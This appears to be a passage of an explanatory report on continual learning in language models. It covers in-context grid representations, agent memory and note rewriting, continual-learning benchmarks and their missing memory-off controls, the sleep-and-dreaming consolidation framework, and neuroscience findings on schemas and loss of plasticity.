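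Written reasoning could in principle make up for a representation the model doesn't use, because the model can write the map down and then read it as text. But the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were mixed, and it sometimes did much better with reasoning switched off. Researchers also can't inspect the internal states of these models, so they can't rule out that the models fail because they don't encode the grid at all.

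### Demonstrations from other grids

The most direct reply so far is *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), by Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, including Park. They gave models up to 32 solved problems before the test problem. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples of the two-step rule and a correct answer, with the words in different places. The model could not copy the answer from a demonstration, but it could learn what kind of problem to solve. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in three Qwen3 models and on all five arrangements, even when the arrangements in the demonstrations had a different shape from the one in the test problem.

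The number of demonstrations before the test problem did not much change how well the states for its walk fitted the grid, as measured by Dirichlet energy and by the accuracy of a probe for neighbouring words. Measuring only the geometry would not have distinguished a model that failed the task from one that did better.

To measure how much the model uses the grid, Matsutani and colleagues removed the information about neighbours from the states for the test walk. They trained a probe to find this information, erased the directions the probe used, and repeated this up to twenty times in case the information survived elsewhere. As a control, they erased random directions, matched in number and in how much they changed each state. This deals with the weakness in Ransome's control. Erasing the grid information made the answers worse than erasing random directions, and the difference was larger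 with demonstrations than without. The control does not cover other information the task requires. The researchers describe the model's use of the grid as still partial.

The demonstrations also changed where the model encoded the grid. A probe trained on states with many demonstrations could not read the grid from states without any, although a new probe could. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the representation moves to a subspace from which later layers can read it more easily. This is plausible, but they did not test it by moving the representation there themselves and checking whether accuracy improved. Their other measurements fit the idea that the model makes more use of the walk. With more demonstrations, the final position attended relatively more to the walk. The words in the rule's examples, which Lepori and colleagues had found to fit the grid poorly, also fitted it better.

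When the researchers shuffled the test problem's walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models scored only slightly lower. So much of their improvement must have come from something other than the grid, probably from learning to rule out words that the examples had already used. Stronger models may rely on this less. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 percent with 32 demonstrations and no written reasoning, whereas ruling out used words should succeed only about a third of the time on the 4×4 grid, or somewhat more often if the walk missed a word. Researchers could check this by shuffling the walk in the model's prompt, though they can't erase the grid from inside a closed model.

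Other studies vary the task in ways that could distinguish a model that has formed a map from one that only copies from the prompt. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk runs over hidden nodes, and the model sees only a word drawn at random from the current node's set. Two words can therefore belong to neighbouring nodes without ever having appeared together, so the task could test whether the model treats them as neighbours. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different inference task and transferred the relations among items from one prompt to another, with a random subspace as the control. This tests whether the relations affect the answers independently of the particular words.

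### Where this leaves the grid

The word grid passes the checklist's test for re-encoding, because the model's states for sixteen familiar words change in relation to one another, and shuffling the units of a layer could not cause that. But neighbour mixing can cause it by adding a record of the preceding word to each state, which is close to accumulation. Comparing relations among familiar items is therefore a less reliable test for re-encoding than it first seemed.

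The evidence that models use the changed geometry is moderate in the original task, where removing the subspace lowers performance by about 20 points, and weaker in the two-step task. The main gap is reach. Llama-3.1-8B can continue a walk successfully, but this doesn't require reach, and the open-weight models that Lepori and colleagues tested mostly failed when the task required it. The results with demonstrations suggest that this limit is not fixed, because a model with the same weights and an equally clear grid can use the grid to different degrees. The strongest candidate for reorganisation is now a model like GPT-6.1-Terra, whose answers suggest reach, but outside researchers cannot examine its internal states. Even in such a model, the change would last only while the walk stayed in the prompt, unless the system had memory that lasted beyond the prompt.

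## Agents with a fixed model and a growing memory

Many agents (language models that act through software tools) save text after each task and put some of it into later prompts. Their weights stay fixed, so this external memory holds everything they carry from one task to the next. People disagree about whether to call this learning. When an agent rewrites its notes, it is hard to tell whether it has reorganised what it knows or only shortened the notes.

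### How an experience becomes a note

The details vary between systems, but the process usually has four steps.

1. The agent works on a task, and the harness (the software around the model) logs its messages, tool calls and results.
2. A language model condenses the log. In the pipeline described in *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), this "distiller" keeps the goal, the decisive steps and any stored notes that the agent used or contradicted. It cannot write to the memory itself.
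3. Another model, the curator, decides which parts are worth keeping and updates the memory.
4. When a new task starts, the harness retrieves entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. *SkillForge* (2026) instead adds a list of skill names, each with a line on when to use it, and the agent requests the full text of those it wants.

The memory entries can be facts about the environment, records of particular episodes, or skills, which are reusable procedures. In *Ask Only When Needed* (2026), a model extracts facts and episodes from single logs, and skills from groups of successful or failed attempts. It also compares pairs of attempts at the same task, preferably pairs that began identically before diverging, because this makes it easier to trace the difference in outcome to a particular decision.

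Some systems keep both specific and general entries. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes one, ExpeL, which writes general insights based on many tasks and retrieves them along with relevant past logs.

### Is it learning if the weights stay fixed?

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that learning means updating a model's weights. On this view, an assistant that saves notes about a user is like Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body, which he can check without having learned anything. The article similarly compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but couldn't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

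*Continual Learning Exam*, by contrast, uses an update equation in which learning is a lasting change to the weights, the external memory or both, provided the aim is to do better on later tasks. One argument for this view is that installing a program lets a computer do something new without changing its processor. Leonard's tattoos in the film *Memento* also affect what he does next, unlike a diary he never opened.

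Part of this dispute is about the word "learning". Both sides can agree that an agent's notes sometimes improve its later work and that deleting them removes the improvement. They may still disagree about how much notes can improve what a fixed model does. A model can only use a note in ways its weights already allow, so a note on Hungarian grammar is of little use to a model that can't apply grammatical rules. Nobody knows in general where this limit lies. Transformer also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects scaling up current systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

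One way to make progress is to give the same tasks to systems that change their weights and systems that change only their prompts.

### Eight methods on one model

In July 2026, researchers published a comparison of eight methods, using the model Qwen3-8B for most of the experiments.

| Method | What changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt, which a language model revises after reviewing attempts |
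| ACE | A "playbook" of lessons placed in the prompt |
| SFT | The weights, by imitating correct answers |
| SDFT | The weights, by matching a copy of the model that has seen a worked answer |
| GRPO | The weights, by reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each question |
| SDPO | The weights, by favouring the model's higher-scoring answers over its lower-scoring ones |
| Cartridges | A trained block of internal state that stands in for a long text, while the weights stay fixed |
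| In-place TTT | Some of the weights, as the model processes text |

In one experiment, each method learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then to answer questions about biology. After every stage, the researchers tested all three skills. This produces a table in which Rᵢⱼ is the accuracy on task j after stage i, and R₀ⱼ is the accuracy before any training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced two widely used summaries of such tables in 2017. For T tasks, and with the untrained model's score as the baseline, they are

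backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (R_Tⱼ − Rⱼⱼ), for j from 1 to T − 1

forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ (Rⱼ₋₁,ⱼ − R₀ⱼ), for j from 2 to T

Backward transfer is how much the score on a task changes between the end of its own stage and the end of the whole sequence. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer is how much the earlier stages raise the score on a task before the system trains on it.

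*iSDFT* (2026) gives a full set of scores for SDFT on two tasks, with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B.

| | Tool use | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3% | 22.2% |
| After training on tool use | 51.5% | 29.9% |
| After training on science | 49.4% | 53.4% |

Backward transfer is 49.4 − 51.5 = −2.1 points, and forward transfer is 29.9 − 22.2 = 7.7 points. The model therefore got slightly worse at tool use, and training on tool use had already made it better at science.

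This forward transfer is weak evidence that the model could now learn science more easily. The method that *iSDFT* proposes had higher forward transfer than SDFT, at 9.9 points, but then gained about as much from training on science (23.7 points, compared with 23.5 for SDFT). An investigator would also have to train a copy on science alone to find out whether either model learned science faster because of tool use. Forward transfer may also come simply from learning to follow answer formats. In the three-stage experiment with eight methods, a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

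In that experiment, the prompt-based methods adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on future tasks. The distillation methods accumulated knowledge more steadily, and the compression methods did little to help the model learn new tasks. The tests had only 50 questions on tool use, so each question was worth two percentage points. The stability of distillation may also depend on the setting. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), SDPO got much worse when the kind of training data changed, and reordering the data only partly helped. After training on mathematics alone, the model scored 35.2 percent on science with GRPO and 21.9 percent with SDPO.

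The comparison of the eight methods also included a test of changing facts. Training took place in three stages, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and a separate test covered 50 facts that had stayed the same. GEPA wrote the new facts into the prompt. Its score on changed facts, based on how many words matched the correct answer, was 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, the best of any method. But its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its procedure didn't reward preserving those facts, so its edits could overwrite useful parts of the prompt. This kind of forgetting is easy to reverse by restoring the old prompt.

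SDFT seemed to forget more, as its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. However, many of the changes in the Wikipedia data only affected formatting or lists. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT and SDPO both scored close to the untrained model on unchanged facts. The data and scoring therefore caused part of the apparent conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones.

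In a third test, the methods used company reports to predict whether share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days, learning from one year of reports at a time from 2015 to 2020. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from about 50 to about 62 percent. GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on later years, and GEPA mostly added general advice on financial analysis to its prompt. These results are noisy because by the end only one later year remains, with about 50 test reports, and guessing would get at least 31 of 50 right about 6 percent of the time.

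The last test was closest to how people use agents. The agent had to complete a chain of steps in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. The smaller Qwen3-8B failed all these chains at first but completed 40 percent after fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts. The two methods used different models and sources of experience, so these results don't show which is better. The playbook also had no separate test set, so it may contain advice about the chains used to evaluate it.

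Neither prompts nor weight updates did better overall in the tests. Text alone can improve a fixed model's later performance, but these scores don't show whether the text holds a general lesson or a list of useful details.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) looks more directly for shared lessons, on the same sequence of tasks in tool use, finance and biology. Its system builds a collection of instructions, such as one to extract the relevant figures, write out the calculation and check the result against the source table. The paper then counts how often the system sends a test question to an instruction that at least two of the tasks use. This happened for 41.7 percent of questions in one configuration and 56.3 percent in another. This reuse suggests the instructions are fairly general, but the model might have done just as well on those questions without them.

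### Scores that need a run without memory

*Continual Learning Exam* tests fixed models on professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that an agent must pass in order. In one task, the agent first compares two versions of a processor design and lists the bug fixes that matter. At later levels it uses this list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix, check security and write a notice for customers. The agent works through all 120 tasks in a fixed order and can keep notes and skills throughout.

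Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42.2 percent of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. In a separate run, agents that failed a level got feedback on the general area of the problem and a second attempt. With this help, the same system passed 47.7 percent of levels and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

These scores don't show how much the agent learned. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 76 percent chance of passing any level it reaches. It would pass about 47 percent of all levels and complete 25 percent of the tasks, which is very close to the best system's result. The best system may well have learned something, but it could have reached its overall score without learning.

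The success rate among agents that reach a level also rises during a task. In the run with feedback, a median of 55 percent of tasks that passed the first level also passed the second, while 80 percent of those that passed the fourth also passed the fifth. This could be a sign of learning, or it could be that only the easier tasks get that far. If an agent learns nothing but has a 90 percent chance of passing each level in half the tasks and a 30 percent chance in the others, it passes 60 percent of first levels, 75 percent of the second levels it reaches and 84 percent of the third levels it reaches.

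A memory-off control would help to separate these explanations. *Continual Learning Exam* says that resetting the harness before each task, with everything else the same, "would assess" the contribution of knowledge kept across tasks, but it doesn't report such a run. Comparing one attempt with two doesn't replace this control, because a second attempt adds both feedback and another chance. Comparing harnesses doesn't replace it either, because harnesses differ in much more than their memory. For example, with the same six models and two attempts, the Hermes-Agent harness passed 28.2 percent of levels on average and OpenClaw passed 16.8 percent, but this difference can't be attributed to memory alone.

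An agent that is reset before each task could still learn within a task, and many later levels need files from earlier ones. To measure learning within a task, an investigator could start a fresh agent at level three with all the necessary files but none of the notes. This would be fairly easy to add because the benchmark already allows agents to start at later levels with prepared files.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) did run their systems without memory. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned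 is no longer true.

For each system, Asawa and colleagues compared the average reward with memory, r_on, to the average reward without it, r_off, on the same questions. The gain is

g = (r_on − r_off) / (r_max − r_off)

where r_max is the highest possible average. If an agent saves 20 percent of its queries without memory and 50 percent with it, and the maximum is 100 percent, the gain is 30/80, or 37.5 percent. A strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero, however high its reward.

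The highest gain, 25.4 percent, came from leaving the whole history in the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model gained 18.2 percent with a notepad that it rewrote as it went. ACE gained 8.6 percent and cost more than any other system. Memory helped these agents, but keeping the raw history helped more than the tools designed to improve on it. A gain doesn't show that an agent has reorganised its knowledge, because an agent can save many queries just by remembering the names of the tables.

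### When a rewritten memory is a reorganised one

Suppose an agent orders boxes from a supplier whose website rejects some quantities without giving a reason. The site has accepted orders for 24, 36 and 60 boxes and rejected orders for 30 and 40. The agent could shorten its logs to "accepted: 24, 36, 60; rejected: 30, 40", but this note still contains the same five items. Or it could write "order in multiples of 12". That note replaces all five items, and the agent can also use it to decide what to order when someone asks for 50.

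The second note reorganises the memory because it expresses the old cases in a new way and covers cases that are not on the list. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, similarly distinguishes reflecting on a single attempt from abstracting across many, for example by comparing successes with failures. A rewrite that only merges duplicates or removes details is closer to accumulation, however often the agent does it.

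Rewriting the notes may not change the agent as a whole. A capable model with all five logs in its prompt might infer that the accepted quantities are multiples of 12 and order 48 or 60 boxes without any rule in its notes. Rewriting would then save reading time but leave the agent's abilities the same. The model might also fail to retrieve the rule, or read it without applying it. In either case the note, like an inert representation, would have no effect on what the agent does.

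Reorganising a memory can also make it worse. If the agent had seen only that the site accepts 24 and 36 and rejects 30, "multiples of 4" would fit just as well as "multiples of 12". An agent that wrote down the wrong rule and deleted the logs could no longer check the rule against them, which is a good reason to keep old records alongside general insights.

### A memory rewritten every night

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested an agent that reorganises its notes overnight. The agent, a fixed Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it read the day's transcript and its existing memory, then added, updated or merged items. The memory limit rose from 19,500 tokens after the first night to 117,000 after the tenth. In the comparison condition, the agent did no rewriting, and its memory held only as much of the end of the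 day's transcript as fitted within the same limit.

To test whether the agent could apply what it had learned, Zou included 12 facts about the user in each history, none of them written as an instruction. For example, one user asks how to repot a plant and later mentions running out of time halfway, with the roots exposed. An agent that infers that this user has only about 15 minutes at a time should divide later tasks into short parts. As a control, he first tested whether the model acted on each fact without any notes, and dropped the facts it acted on at least a fifth of the time.

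| After ten days | Recent transcript only | Rewritten memory |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 14% | 76% |
| Questions that need several conversations | 0% | 71% |
| Facts applied to similar tasks | 8% | 64% |
| Facts applied to different tasks | 8% | 53% |

The rewritten memory was much more useful, but this comparison can't show that its form was the reason. It covered all ten days, while the recent transcript at the end covered at most 117,000 of the about 1.3 million tokens the agent had seen, or 9 percent. A score of 14 percent is roughly what one would expect if the agent could answer only questions about that part. A fairer comparison would let the agent search the complete transcripts and read passages of the same total length.

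The results for different tasks are some evidence of reach, but a single well-chosen note, such as "the user has about 15 minutes at a time", would be enough for a capable model to plan many kinds of task. Zou suggests that the agent applied its notes using general abilities it already had, though he did not test this. The estimates are also uncertain, because there were only three histories and the score for different tasks had a standard deviation of 17 points across them.

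The study mainly tested the idea that dreams help a learner generalise by replaying experience in a distorted form. Zou corrupted part of the transcript before each nightly rewrite. This did not improve the agent's use of facts in any condition. When he changed details in 40 percent of the messages to plausible wrong ones, recall fell from 76 to 60 percent. Inserting passages from *Moby-Dick* instead had no consistent effect, apparently because the model identified them as out of place and omitted them.

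The corrupted details are evidence that the agent relies on the contents of its memory. For some questions, the answer appeared in several messages, and the corruption changed only some of them. The agent answered 40 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 75 percent without corruption, even though the transcript had contained a correct version. Rewriting can therefore turn one wrong message into a lasting false belief.

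### Raw records or distilled notes

*Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a more direct comparison of raw logs with notes. A coding agent solved 52.2 percent of problems without memory, 53.4 percent with raw logs of earlier work, and significantly more with short insights drawn from such logs. The suggested reason is that raw logs are full of details, such as file paths, that don't apply to the next problem.

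*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes an agent that caused errors by copying commands too closely from the log of a machine learning task in another set of problems. The agent succeeded when it instead received a general insight, which was to read the evaluation requirements and inspect the data-loading code first. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows how an accurate record can still mislead an agent.

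These results seem to conflict with those of Asawa and colleagues, whose agents did best with their full history. One likely explanation is that each of their agents stayed in the same environment. The exact name of a table remains useful for the next question about the same database, but a summary may leave it out. A file path from one software project, however, is usually useless in another. Raw records may therefore be better for familiar tasks and distilled notes for unfamiliar ones. Another possible explanation is that a complete history lets the model compare many cases, while one or two retrieved logs do not.

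The design of *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) could help decide between these explanations. The agent attempts each task with no memory, with records of earlier attempts, and with a skill distilled from those records. The mix of earlier attempts ranges from all successful to all failed. Because the records and the skill come from the same experience, a difference in performance between those two conditions is easier to attribute to the distillation.

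### A test with four memories and two kinds of task

An investigator could extend this design to separate the effects of having a memory, having the right memory and having rewritten it. First, an agent works through a series of tasks and writes notes. The investigator then freezes the notes and tests copies of the agent with four different memories:

- off: no memory
- swapped: notes of the same length and format from an agent that worked in an unrelated environment
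- raw logs: the logs from which the agent wrote its notes
- on: the agent's own rewritten notes

Each copy attempts familiar tasks, which closely resemble those in the logs, and unfamiliar ones, which look different but follow the same underlying rules. In the supplier example, another order for 36 boxes is familiar, while an order for 500 is less familiar. The unfamiliar tasks must have something in common with the logged ones, because no memory can help with a supplier whose rules are unrelated.

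The success rates below are invented. In all three outcomes, rewritten notes help equally on familiar tasks.

| Memory | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar, outcome A | Unfamiliar, outcome B | Unfamiliar, outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Swapped | 42% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Raw logs | 70% | 34% | 34% | 50% |
| On | 72% | 50% | 35% | 50% |

The swapped memory adds only one or two points, so general advice and a longer prompt explain little of the improvement. On familiar tasks, the agent scores 30 points higher with its own notes than with swapped ones, but only 2 points higher than with raw logs. It therefore benefits from its experience on these tasks but gains almost nothing from rewriting that experience as notes.

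The unfamiliar tasks separate the three outcomes. In outcome A, the agent scores 16 points higher with the notes than with the raw logs, which suggests that rewriting produced something the model couldn't easily get from the logs. In outcome B, neither memory helps much, as expected if the notes are mainly a shorter list of cases. In outcome C, the agent handles new cases equally well with the notes or the logs. An investigator who had tested only with memory on and off would have seen the same 20-point improvement in A and C and might have credited the notes in both.

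The test needs many tasks. With 200 separate tasks in each cell, the 16-point difference in outcome A has a standard error of about 5 points. The extra benefit of rewriting on unfamiliar tasks compared with familiar ones is 14 points (16 minus 2), with a standard error of about 7. Giving all four copies the same tasks would usually make the comparison more precise.

The comparison with raw logs also has to be fair. If the logs are too long for the prompt, the agent will lose information for reasons unrelated to their form. The investigator could first choose a series of tasks short enough for all the logs to fit, to test whether rewriting adds anything when space is not a problem. The investigator could then repeat the test with the same token limit for logs and notes, to see whether rewriting makes better use of limited space.

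Outcome A would not show whether the model encodes familiar items differently. To test this, the investigator would need an open-weight model, so that she can read its internal states. She could compare its states for the old orders when the prompt contains the logs and when it contains the rule, then intervene on any difference to see whether the answers depend on it. As with the word grid, the states might differ only because the prompts contain different words.

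An agent with a fixed model could in principle also develop, because a note can change how it learns. After several unexplained rejections, it might write "when a site rejects a number, try one slightly higher and one slightly lower". This could help it find a new supplier's rule in fewer orders. To test this, the investigator would unfreeze the memories and give a new series of tasks to the copies with notes and the copies with raw logs. She would have to measure both where each copy starts and how quickly it improves, because a copy that starts ten points ahead and keeps the same lead has not become a faster learner.

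## Models that keep updating their weights after release

A model that writes its experience into its weights does not depend on saved notes, but each update may damage what it already knew, as happened with the invented facts in Qwen3. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting this damage with a model that alternates between taking in new material and processing it offline.

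Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced the method to a wider audience on 27 October 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the architecture is fixed and people set the training rules, correcting some readers' belief that the model redesigns itself. It describes the method's use in Google's products only as a possibility.

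### Parameters that change at different speeds

The sleep framework builds on an architecture called Hope, introduced in *Nested Learning* (2025). In an ordinary transformer, attention combines information from across the prompt, and feed-forward blocks hold much of what the model learned in training. Attention starts afresh with each new prompt, while the feed-forward blocks stop changing once training ends. Hope adds speeds in between by replacing each feed-forward block with a chain of blocks. With three blocks, the output for an internal state x is

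y = B₃(B₂(B₁(x)))

B₁ updates its weights most often and B₃ least often, for example every 1,000 steps for B₁, 5,000 for B₂ and 10,000 for B₃. Each block adds up the changes that would have reduced its errors during its interval, then applies them all at once. If an update to B₁ overwrites something useful, a slower block may still hold it.

Hope also replaces attention with a small memory network that adjusts its own weights as it reads. This compresses the text and can lose exact details. In one test, each model had to find the right item among several hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. Hope succeeded 14.8 percent of the time, an ordinary transformer 61.4 percent, and a version of Hope that kept attention 60.8 percent. Hope did better than the transformer on general language tests, but The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* describes the margin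 as small. Gabe Goodhart of IBM, interviewed for IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, said the results do not solve the problem of forgetting.

*Nested Learning* defines memory as any update that an input causes in a network, however long it lasts. This definition suits an architecture with many update speeds, but it doesn't distinguish storing from reorganising, because a block that updates slowly can hold a list of separate facts just as a fast one can.

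### What happens during sleep

Behrouz and colleagues argue that Hope only postpones forgetting, because its capacity never grows and it keeps knowledge at the same level of abstraction. They therefore add a sleep phase, during which the model receives little or no new input. Its first stage, consolidation, takes place whenever a fast block is due for an update:

1. The system calculates the fast block's update but does not apply it yet.
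2. It unlocks a small set of unused parameters, called an expert, in the next slower block.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it was. The student has the updated fast block, without the temporary experts that block had gained in earlier sleeps, and the new expert in the slower block.
4. It trains the new expert, and nothing else, to make the student behave like the teacher.
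5. It applies the fast block's update, clears that block's temporary experts and keeps the new one.

If the fast block updates every 1,000 steps and the slow block every 10,000, the slow block goes through ten consolidations before its own weights change.

The training in step 4 has two parts. In the first, the student writes text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each token. In the second, the student sees the beginning of a text by the teacher and has to continue it. It gets one reward for matching the teacher's continuation in meaning and another for matching it in wording. If both continuations have 20 tokens and it takes 5 edits to turn one into the other, the wording reward is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Continuations that need too many edits get no wording reward.

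Consolidation seems designed more to preserve knowledge than to reorganise it. Training rewards the student for behaving like its teacher, whether or not it finds a better encoding, and a student that matched the teacher perfectly would answer everything as before. The older parameters also stay frozen while the student learns. The new expert may still change how the model encodes familiar items, and its small size might favour a compact rule over a list.

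The second stage, dreaming, allows more change. The model writes synthetic training texts about some material, with an extra expert switched on at random to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system selects the texts that seem most likely to improve the model, along with a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy then does better on a task, the system rewards the model for writing that text. Behrouz and colleagues adapted this from SEAL, a 2025 system by Zweiger and colleagues.

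Over many rounds, the model learns to write texts that it can learn from. This changes U, the procedure in the first section's update equation that turns experience into new weights.

### What the experiments found

One experiment tested whether a model could answer questions about Wikipedia passages that were no longer in its prompt. The model trained on either one passage at a time or 200 together.

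| | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four update speeds | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| The same without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Sleep raised the score on one passage by 17.0 points, and removing dreaming eliminated 13.2 of those points. Dreaming may help for the same reason that varied examples helped Qwen3 use invented facts, since both present the same information in several forms.

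The random expert is meant to connect distant areas of knowledge, but removing it lowered scores by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. The test with 200 passages had 974 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. These drops are therefore weak evidence that mixing in unrelated knowledge helps. The model also learned the 200 passages in a single training run, so the test provides little evidence about repeated updates.

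In a translation experiment more relevant to repeated updates, models learned Manchu and Kalamang, which were absent from their original training, one after the other. A model that learned both languages only from its prompt did much worse than when it learned each separately. Hope retained more with each added stage of consolidation, and with three stages it nearly matched its scores for the languages learned separately. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the prompt alone on at least one of the languages.

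In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B learned to write dreams for 11 visual puzzles and was then tested on 8 new ones. Behrouz and colleagues excluded puzzles the model could not solve under standard settings. For each new puzzle, the model wrote five dreams and trained on each separately. Training on a dream led to the correct answer in 32 of 40 attempts (80 percent), compared with 29 (72.5 percent) for SEAL and 4 (10 percent) for training on synthetic examples without dreaming.

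Of the experiments, this one comes closest to showing an effect on later learning, because practice on earlier puzzles seems to have helped the model learn from new ones. But SEAL did almost as well without consolidation, so the improvement probably came from learning to write useful training data, which both methods do.

The improvements in mathematics were small. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, Qwen3-8B scored 79.2 percent with consolidation and 76.6 percent with a similar method that distils a model into itself without adding parameters, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. Consolidation without the added parameters scored 78.2 percent. Behrouz and colleagues say that every component helps, but removing the reward for matching the teacher's meaning raised the score on the 2025 problems from 69.0 to 69.2 percent.

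Together, the experiments address some of the five questions much better than others.

| Question | Evidence from the sleep experiments | What they leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | None | Whether familiar items change in relation to one another |
| Use | Removing parts of the training lowers most scores | Whether answers depend on a new encoding |
| Reach | Success on new puzzles and mathematics problems | Whether a new encoding made this possible |
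| Persistence | Answers without the passage; much of the first language survives the second | Retention over hundreds of updates |
| Effect on later learning | Better learning from new puzzles | Whether consolidated knowledge speeds up learning |

A separate 2026 paper, also called *Language Models Need Sleep*, varies how many offline passes a model makes over recent text. The model then writes the result into fast-changing weights and clears the text from its working memory. More passes improved performance, especially on examples that needed deeper reasoning. Extra passes add no new records, so the gain must come from what the model does with the records it has. But the model may have worked out intermediate steps in advance without changing how it encodes what it already knew.

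### When earlier learning makes later learning faster

The clearest evidence that existing knowledge can speed up new learning comes from a 2007 study in which Tse and colleagues trained rats to associate six flavours with six places in an arena. A rat first tasted a flavour, then had to dig in the right place for more of it. Learning the six pairs took weeks, but the rats then needed only one trial with each of two new pairs to remember them a day later.

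The new memories also took unusually little time to become independent of the hippocampus, a brain region important for forming memories. Rats that had their hippocampus removed two days after learning the new pairs still remembered them. Tse and colleagues proposed that the rats had built a schema, an organised body of knowledge that the new pairs fitted into.

The rats might also have learned faster because they had general practice at digging and tasting. To test this, the researchers kept changing the pairings in one condition, so the rats got practice but could not form a stable schema. One trial was then not enough for them to learn a new pairing. This control is close to the one in the checklist.

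McClelland reproduced the main effect in 2013 with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals. The network quickly learned a new item consistent with those facts, such as another typical bird, with little harm to its existing knowledge. Rapidly learning an inconsistent item, such as a penguin, interfered with its knowledge of other animals.

Earlier learning can make a new fact faster to learn, as a network with two connections shows. One connection, w, runs from a new bird to a hidden unit for birds, and the other, c, runs from that unit to "has wings". The network's answer is y = cw, and the correct value is 1. Training changes w in proportion to c(1 − y), so the gap between y and 1 shrinks at a rate of c². If earlier learning has made c equal to 1, the gap halves in 0.69 units of time. If c is 0.1 and stays there, this takes 69 units. In practice, training would also increase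 c, but the network would still start far more slowly.

The network can learn the new bird without changing c. It places the bird within its existing encoding, much as Shi's method placed a new fact within a language model's existing encoding of countries. Fast learning can therefore be evidence that an earlier reorganisation was useful, even when the fast learning itself reorganises nothing. If the hidden unit for birds formed by re-encoding known birds, and this makes the next bird easy to learn, then the re-encoding and the fast learning together look like the beginning of development.

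### When earlier learning makes later learning harder

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity. It is distinct from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network to distinguish one pair of image classes after another. Its accuracy was as high as 89 percent on early tasks but had fallen to 77 percent by the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

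Another experiment compared a network trained on a growing set of image classes with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network did better at first but fell behind as the number of classes grew. Testing only early or only late would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether earlier learning helps.

Researchers use several measures to look for the cause. The simplest is the share of inactive units. A common type of unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit contributes nothing to the network's output, and training can no longer change its incoming weights.

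Effective rank measures how many independent directions a layer's activity uses. Let pᵢ be each direction's share of the total strength, calculated from the singular values of the layer's table of activity. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 percent of the strength and the others have 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. New tasks may then be hard to learn because the layer provides few distinct features to build on.

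But a low rank isn't always a sign of damage, because activity can also become concentrated in a few directions when a network learns a good rule. The network that learned modular addition, for example, needed only a few frequencies to answer every sum. Lyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks often lose plasticity even without inactive units, and linked the problem to changes in the curvature of the loss function. In 2024 they found several separate causes, and no remedy for a single cause worked in every case.

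These measures can suggest why a network has stopped learning well, but testing it on new tasks is the only way to confirm that it has. Dohare and colleagues restored much of the lost ability to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units. The sleep framework adds new parameters and resets temporary ones, which might have a similar benefit. The published experiments do not show whether it does, because they do not follow learning over thousands of updates.

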